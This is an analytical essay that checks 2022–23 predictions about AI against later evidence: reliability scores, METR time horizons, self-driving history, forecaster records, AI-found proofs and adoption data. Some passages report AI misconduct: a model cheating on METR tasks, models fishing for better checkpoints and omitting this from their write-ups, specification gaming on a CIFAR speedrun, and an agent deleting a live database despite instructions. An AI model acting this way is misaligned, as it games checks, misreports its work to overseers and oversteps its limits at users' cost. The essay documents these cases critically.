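- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it is right.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm results when it does.

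The measure of consistent results for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The overall score is the average across tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Score for that task |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Suppose two agents each try ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 60% of their runs. One solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, so it scores 1. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04.

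The score has two quirks. An agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent, so if it improves from zero successes in five runs to three, its score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would be pleased. Also, with only five runs, an agent can look consistent by luck. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but over five runs it would average 0.20.

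The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the tools' formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. After finishing, agents rated their own confidence.

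Over those two years, accuracy rose far more than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

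The overall score rose slowly partly because two of its measures, which make up two ninths of the total, had little room to improve. Most models already coped well with broken tools and changed formats. The individual measures give more convincing evidence of slow progress. Repeatability improved little, and on GAIA agents got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But models' reported confidence came noticeably closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer rules.

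Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety from the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have an excellent average. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Outside the laboratory, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable without supervision.

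### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The Princeton tests ended before the strongest models of autumn 2026 came out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested those models on questions that people usually answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The Google team asked each of 18 models every question six times.

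The team used these runs to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The last column below shows what that chance would be if every answer were independent and equally likely to be right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
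| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The first five models averaged about 86% when they had to be right every time, down from 96–98%. Independent errors would have caused a much larger drop, but repeated answers to one question tended to succeed or fail together. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where asking again doesn't help. The rest came from questions it got right only sometimes, where asking again can help.

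Errors on different versions of a question were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering one version correctly four times. If its errors were independent across the four versions, it would have a 77.4% chance of doing so on all of them, close to the 80.5% in the table. A model's success with one wording or picture was therefore weak evidence that it would succeed with the next. Someone with a fixed testing budget should usually spend most of it on varied cases, with enough repeats to spot unstable answers.

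The team kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had got it wrong and the failure had "shock value", meaning that it looked absurd, so these aren't error rates for everyday questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's all-correct rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A firm that processes text would therefore see different error rates from one that inspects photographs.

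Four people, working without tools, answered each original question once and were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody tested how often one person could get 16 in a row, so we can't conclude from the exam that people are more reliable than the best models. But the models often failed where people didn't. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest tasks for models, though people found them among the easiest. A checker who looks only for the mistakes a colleague would make could miss the models' mistakes.

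### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizon, which measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, also depends on the required success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times experts on more than a hundred tasks, has each model try every task six times, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the usual headline figure, is one point on this curve. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

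Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
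| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete at that success rate, by a factor of four to ten. It can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of both at 80%. The confidence intervals overlap so much that none of these rankings is certain.

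Many uses need a success rate far above 80%. Putting the Mythos Preview figures into METR's formula gives a horizon of about 68 minutes at 90% success and three and a half minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon isn't measured separately. METR (2026) points out that the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The 99% estimate therefore indicates only how quickly the permitted task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

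Reliability also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can identify the tasks in the first third may already be able to delegate them.

Newer models have been harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take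 a person about a working week, and that task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If this one is too, and a working week is 40 hours, the earlier ratios would put the 80% horizon between 4 and 10 hours.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

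The larger dispute is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, but METR says that real jobs are messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. One forecast put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

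Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from a different index, so it is not a METR measurement, and some of the companies' research tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview is about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Other workplace trials point the same way, and none of the six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR's trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but a firm needs success rates from its own work to decide how long a task to give them.

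### Self-driving cars

Driving is the best-documented case of a technology that worked in demonstrations long before it was reliable enough to use alone. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the pedals themselves and steered for the other 52 miles, so one of them had to stay alert for the whole drive.

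In 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one travelled 7.4 miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a similar course. Google started its own project in 2009, and its cars were soon driving on public roads with a person ready to take over.

Confident forecasts followed. In 2016 Ford promised that by 2021 it would run a ride service using cars without steering wheels, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. None of these predictions came true on time.

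Google's reports to California's regulator were better evidence. They show that its test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 5,100 miles in 2016. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. The comparison is crude, because most takeovers prevented something milder than a crash, but it shows how much the cars might still have had to improve. At the 2016 rate of improvement, they would have reached the human figure around 2020. By 2018 they were averaging about 11,000 miles between takeovers, and at that slower rate of improvement they would have reached it around 2028.

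Human supervision turned out to be a weak check. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her. The employee supposed to watch the road had been streaming a television show on a phone.

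Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Some of its rivals gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week the previous autumn. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

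The evidence on deaths is weaker. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the 20 clean trials, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's 127 million miles would have been too few even with no deaths. Serious injuries are much more common, so Waymo had enough data to draw useful conclusions about them.

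Waymo limited its service to particular cities, mapped them in detail, and let a car stop and request advice from a remote worker when its software was uncertain. Many situations that might have led to a crash led instead to a delay, which passengers can tolerate. A weakness of this arrangement appeared in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. So many cars requested help at once that replies slowed down, some cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. An estimate that treated each car's problems as independent would have missed this risk.

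The sceptics were right that driverless cars would miss their forecast dates because rare situations would take far longer to solve than ordinary driving. The optimists were still right that the technology would work, and the missed deadlines were not evidence that it never would. But a car that could operate without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 still couldn't in most of the world five years later.

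This history applies to only some uses of generative AI. A driverless car has little value until it is extremely reliable, while a chatbot's draft can be useful immediately to someone able to correct it. Long delays in driving are therefore a poor reason to expect equally long delays in writing or programming, but a better guide to agents that act without review. Before a company lets an agent send payments by itself, it should know how many payments the agent has handled without help, how many it got wrong and what those mistakes cost.

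## Checking the claims of 2022–23 against what models did later

Reliability tests measure a system as it is when tested. Most of the bold claims of 2022–23 were about future systems, and we can now check them against four years of newer models.

If the early demos reflected a broad gain in ability, later models should have improved at tasks far from writing and drawing, and should have stopped making old mistakes without engineers having to fix each one. If the demos only made the technology look more capable than it was, fixes should have worked on the published examples but not on similar ones.

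### Distant tasks and old mistakes

Moving a robot arm is very different from writing text. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot controller that started as a model trained on pictures and text from the web. When someone told it to pick up the extinct animal, the arm chose a toy dinosaur from a table of toys. Its training on robot movements had not covered extinction, so the idea must have come from the web. Beyond this demo, the company reported a success rate of 62% in unfamiliar situations, up from 32% for the previous controller.

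The essay Brooks published in March 2023 is a convenient source of old mistakes. It includes a test by the economist Gary Smith, who told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car "because it was too small" and asked what was too small. ChatGPT said the table, then agreed that a smaller car might help. Other examples, which Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected, involved small numbers and a Python program with faulty indentation.

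Later models may have been trained on the published sentence, so testing them on twenty new sentences of the same kind is better than rerunning it. If a model gets Smith's sentence right and the new ones wrong, someone has patched that example. Even if it gets them all right, the company may have trained it on thousands of similar sentences.

By this standard the record is good but uneven. Current models easily handle new sentences like Smith's and write long working programs. Trouble with small numbers has lasted longer in pictures. In November 2026, counting was still among the hardest tasks in Google's exam of easy questions.

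Office work is a test that AI companies are less likely to have trained their models for. A researcher at Epoch AI once tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65% on a larger set of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is hard to explain as companies fixing particular mistakes.

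### Keeping score

A claim needs a deadline and a fixed criterion before anyone can score it. The scorer should also include every prediction the person made on a given occasion, because picking three claims out of twenty can make anyone look foolish or wise.

Claims can be compared more fairly when they include probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Few commentators in 2022–23 gave probabilities, so most of their claims can only be given verdicts such as "right", "wrong" and "open".

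In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks graded his 2018 forecasts for the eighth year running, keeping their original wording, and he intends to continue until 2050. But in many of them he predicted only that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. A pessimist is unlikely to get such a forecast wrong, because it counts as correct even if the event happens ten years after that year. Brooks says he was a little too optimistic overall.

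Brooks also grades his own predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he ruled on seven forecasts before their deadlines. One was that fifty big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He had meant taxis that need no remote human help, but he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which makes his forecast less likely to prove right. Another of his rules favours him. When something seems to have arrived sooner than he expected, but with people helping behind the scenes, he grades it "hemming and hawing" and still claims accuracy. His reasoning is defensible, but grades from an outside judge would be more convincing.

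Saving transcripts also helps. In Brooks's 2023 account of his Mac problem, ChatGPT's instructions were right for the older type, but in 2026 he recalled that it had made up functions. Both accounts may be true of the same conversation, but nobody can rerun the test without his exact questions.

### Brooks's predictions to 2030

The 2023 essay ends with nine predictions for the years to 2030. This is how they stand in December 2026:

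| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia becomes the standard authority on just about everything | Open, with no agreed way to measure it |
| Reliable applications have to be "super-boxed in", which severely limits their creativity | Half right |
| Creative applications still fail horribly at times, and arguably steal from artists | Right |
| No viable robotics application makes meaningful use of GPTs | Open |
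| It gets easier to build software that looks like existing software | Right |
| Confusion about copyright in code creates a business in certifying it | Right about the confusion, mostly wrong about the business |
| People build surprising things that nobody has yet conceived | Right, but it could hardly fail |
| Deliberate misinformation drowns out any signal at all | Right about the misinformation, too strong about the effect |
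| New categories of pornography appear | Right |

That is a good record, with three claims clearly right and none completely wrong. On copyright, the big software companies mostly offered to cover their customers' legal costs, which reduced the need for certificates.

Whether the robotics prediction comes true depends on what "viable" and "meaningful" mean. Brooks reasoned that a GPT has no way to connect words to the world, so a robot taking orders from one would be like a person listening to Klingon. RT-2 undermined that argument within four months by connecting "extinct animal" to a plastic dinosaur. The prediction may still come true. In January 2026 Brooks noted that when humanoid robots handled objects in front of an audience, a person was operating them remotely, and that their batteries lasted minutes. He also quoted company founders who thought their own industry was overhyped. Brooks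 didn't set a criterion for success, so both sides may claim to be right in 2030. A fair one might be that paying customers use the robots for a year without remote operators, and that the robots do clearly worse without the language model.

He still favours boxing models in. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote in January, citing coding assistants as an example of successful restraint. He is right that coding agents do better when tests catch their mistakes. But a test that rejects bad output need not limit what the model tries, and the mathematical results of 2026 show how creative a model can be when its output has to pass very strict checks.

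His explanations have held up worse than his predictions. He wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason", but in July 2025 successors to those models wrote Olympiad proofs at gold-medal standard.

### Marcus's report card

In March 2024, two years after publishing *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus graded about twenty of its statements in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked none of them wrong, repeatedly wrote "Still true", and concluded that the article was "right on the money".

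Many of the statements were almost impossible to prove wrong. "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors" remains true as long as people find such errors often enough to complain about them. A testable version would specify a set of questions, an error rate and a year. One verdict was wrong when he wrote it. He said self-driving cars had "still no commercial rollout", but Waymo had opened its driverless service more than three years earlier.

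Two other claims look worse now. Marcus repeated that deep learning is at its best when rough results are enough and stakes are low. Mathematics needs exact results, because one false step invalidates a proof. He also said that several prominent people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, recognised that a plateau might be coming. Six months later the first reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI's index began to rise faster.

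Marcus did better with claims about a particular system. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts fluently and reason unreliably. GPT-4's documentation, as quoted by Brooks, described "a tendency to make up facts, to double-down on incorrect information". In 2024 Marcus wrote that the field needed a "paradigm shift", and the main dispute about later developments is whether they amounted to one.

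His most useful forecast dates from May 2022, when Elon Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet against it and named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029, three of which would have to fall for him to lose:

- follow a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
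- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check

Models look close to doing the last of these, now that they write enormous machine-checked proofs. The cooking task seems out of reach for now. Whether models can do the other three depends largely on how strictly we read "accurately", "reliably" and "bug-free". Few human programmers could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

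### Dated claims by optimists

Optimists made dated claims in the same period:

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, September 2022 | People will no longer do "prompt engineering" | September 2027 | Mostly right for everyday use |
| Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, January 2023 | An AI will get As on five of six of economist Bryan Caplan's exams | January 2029 | On course: GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
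| Bill Gates, April 2023 | Chatbots will help pupils with reading and writing, as a teacher's aide would | October 2024 | Half right: the tools existed but were not routine |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, July 2023 | Most outsourced programmers in India will lose their jobs | July 2025 | Wrong: the country's IT industry still employed over five million people |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, November 2023 | AI will be fairly competitive with people | November 2028 | Open |

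The optimists were most accurate about models' exam results and least accurate about jobs, where Hinton's forecast about radiologists also went wrong. Caplan, who bet against Barnett after ChatGPT had scored a D in an exam, expected an A to take years, but a model earned one within two months. Five claims are far too few to calculate a success rate, and newspapers and bloggers thought these five worth repeating, so a full list might prove more or less accurate.

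In March 2021, Altman wrote that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus replied in 2024 that nobody had "reliable versions" of any of that. By the deadline in March 2026, millions of people were asking chatbots about contracts and symptoms. Altman's prediction came true as worded, because he had not said the programs would do these things reliably, but reliability may matter more to patients.

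### How the experts' forecasts moved

Surveys offer a fuller list of forecasts because they record every respondent's answer. AI Impacts asks researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that this date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

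A 13-year shift in one year is unusual for this question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a date of 2060, though it required machines to do only "almost every" task. Researchers had therefore seen GPT-3 and the early image generators without moving the date much. The later shift is decent evidence that the 2022–23 wave surprised people who knew the field, which is part of what "step change" means. It doesn't prove that they were right to be surprised, because excited press coverage may have influenced them too.

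The dates deserve little trust. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, and for every occupation it was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

Tournaments give better evidence because their forecasts can be checked against what happened. In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. By the time *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

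| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results are treated as yes-or-no events, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both groups would have scored better by giving every event a 50% chance. The four results are closely related, because one better model improves several of them at once, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

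The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So a general habit of doubting new technology can't explain their mistakes about AI.

Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but did not clearly beat the trend rule. Anyone who predicts a departure from a trend in AI should probably have a specific reason beyond experience with forecasting. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and specialists at 9%.

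### Creating or remixing

In December 2022 Evans asked how much these systems could create, "as opposed to, well, remix". He thought any originality came from the prompt, much as a photographer's comes from choosing where to point the camera. In his view, a model could make endless disco, or punk if someone described it, but it couldn't detect that people were tired of the old music and wanted something raw. He thought automatic scoring could offer a way past this limit, as it had let AlphaGo find original moves.

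Mathematics also has something close to a scoring rule, and in 2026 it provided the strongest evidence that AI can create. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős thought that for large n the maximum would grow only slightly faster than n. To refute this, the model had to find a way of arranging ever larger sets of points and prove that the number of pairs kept growing faster than Erdős had predicted. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

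The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each rule has a determinant, calculated from how fast each output changes with each input. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of this kind can always undo the first. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample with three inputs. You can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different lists of inputs give the same outputs, which means that no rule can undo it.

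The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The comparison with AlphaGo leaves out this second point. A checker makes search possible, but even a perfect checker is not enough when there are too many candidates to check. The model also has to propose candidates that are much better than random, and its knowledge of existing mathematics presumably helped it do that.

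On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with the company's model Claude, and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

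These results all build on known mathematics, but so does nearly every human proof, so calling them remixes for that reason doesn't separate machines from people. It seems more useful to ask whether experts who already knew the ingredients had managed to combine them. They hadn't, for 80 years on one problem and 167 on another. Evans's camera comparison doesn't fit well either, because "prove the Riemann hypothesis" is about the least original prompt in mathematics. Whatever was new came from the work Alpöge and Claude did afterwards.

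These successes are also a selected sample. When Adamczewski and Bloom counted every attempt, even the best model left most of their Erdős conjectures open. People had posed all three of the famous problems. Evans had asked whether machines could pose questions as well as answer them, and there is much less evidence on that.

### AI doing AI research

AI research is a good place to look for it, because a researcher has to decide what to try next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. The method had to match a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced the technique, and neither had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips to come up with ideas, run experiments and write up the results.

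Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. That gain came mainly from known methods. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of about one point between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, which can look like progress. Fable's notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's left them out.

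Newer models that had probably read the paper during training did better but still did not match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. However, the test covers only one invention, which worked well enough for people to publish it. Most human attempts at a new training method also fail, and a fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found much better results on a narrower question. A person chooses the research problem, the model designs experiments and interprets the results, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Across eight unpublished tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed about 43% (plausible range 23% to 87%) of the computing time that the best human expert needed to reach the same score. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one.

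By that measure, leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Using their final scores instead, Sherburn finds a doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Whether there was a jump depends on the scale used, as it did with AlexNet's error rate.

Together, the two tests suggest that models are already good at working through a research problem that someone has set, but much weaker at finding new ideas. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) supports this, reporting that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

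Evans asked of new kinds of music, "Can you score that?" Research ideas so far can't be scored well. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from the research institute Ai2, explains that small changes in the set-up could produce very different verdicts when language models judged novelty. A model that searches for ideas such a judge rates highly may only find ideas that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Models can also exploit tasks with exact scores. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to its title, Claude Fable 5 both achieved the best result and exploited loopholes in the task.

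The evidence from ordinary research work is also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks for its researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) repeats the caution that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so part of the rise could come from better delegation.

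The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. This doesn't fully fit the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, since computers can check code. One possible reason for the lower success rate is that this code has to be fast and work with a large existing system, which a simple test may not cover.

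### Whether new training methods change the verdict

Sceptics can accept all of these results and still say they prove nobody right. On this view, the later successes came from training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, not from the text prediction behind the 2022 demos. Brooks allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that if GPTs ever seemed original, "some other sort of engine" attached to them would deserve the credit.

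Good evidence supports the objection. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the older, non-reasoning kind. On a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. Making the older kind of model larger would have brought progress, but probably not the Olympiad results of that summer.

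On the other side, the new training starts from a pretrained model and seems to depend on what is already there. In 2022, for instance, Kojima's team greatly improved a model's arithmetic just by telling it to think step by step. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests this more directly by making small random changes to a pretrained model's weights, keeping the versions that do best on a task, and combining their answers. It finds that versions specialised for a task are common close to the original weights. If random search can find them, later training may work partly by bringing out skills that pretraining had already put within reach.

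ResNet won the ImageNet contest in 2015 with a design that AlexNet's makers had not thought of in 2012, yet people still count it as part of what AlexNet began. By the same rule, reasoning models belong to the line of work behind ChatGPT. Optimists who said in 2022 that this line of work would soon solve hard mathematics were therefore right. But on present evidence, larger versions of the same models would not have been enough, and Marcus was right to doubt that they would be. Brooks's "other sort of engine" is harder to judge, because he never specified how different the engine had to be.

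A forecaster in December 2022 could have seen both parts of the later method. Kojima's step-by-step result was seven months old, and Evans's essay explained why automatic feedback had enabled AlphaGo to play original moves. But many other promising combinations were just as visible then, and most of them have produced little.

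## Checking whether people and firms put the technology to use

Evans expected companies to turn more and more of their problems into pattern generation. Benchmark scores and mathematical proofs can't show whether they have done so, so the forecast has to be checked against data on use. Four years on there is plenty of that data, but people often draw conclusions it can't support, such as taking a million sign-ups as proof that a product is valuable or flat profits as proof that nobody benefits from it.

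### What the common measures count

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | People are curious, and the product is easy to try | Whether anyone came back |
| Occasional use | People have found at least one purpose for it | How much they rely on it |
| Daily or weekly use | It is useful enough to become a habit | Whether the work gets better or faster |
| Use in production | A firm trusts it with work that reaches customers | How much of that work it does |
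| Time saved | The size of the gain on a given task | What people do with the spare time |
| Profit | The firm keeps some of the gain | Gains that go to customers, staff or AI suppliers |
| Productivity (output per hour worked) | A firm or country gets more from its labour | The cause, since many other things affect it |

These measures change at different speeds, so sign-ups can surge in a year when profits stay flat. None of them can be used to date a jump in ability, as ChatGPT's first week showed. For the claim that generative AI will change the economy, time saved and productivity are much better evidence than user numbers, but they are harder to measure and take longer to change.

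Companies also choose which measure to publish. In a November 2025 presentation, Evans noted that OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, of whom apparently only 5% paid. He asked why the company announced weekly users rather than daily ones.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the share that reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The change in wording therefore raised the figure by about as many percentage points as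 the following eleven months of growth.

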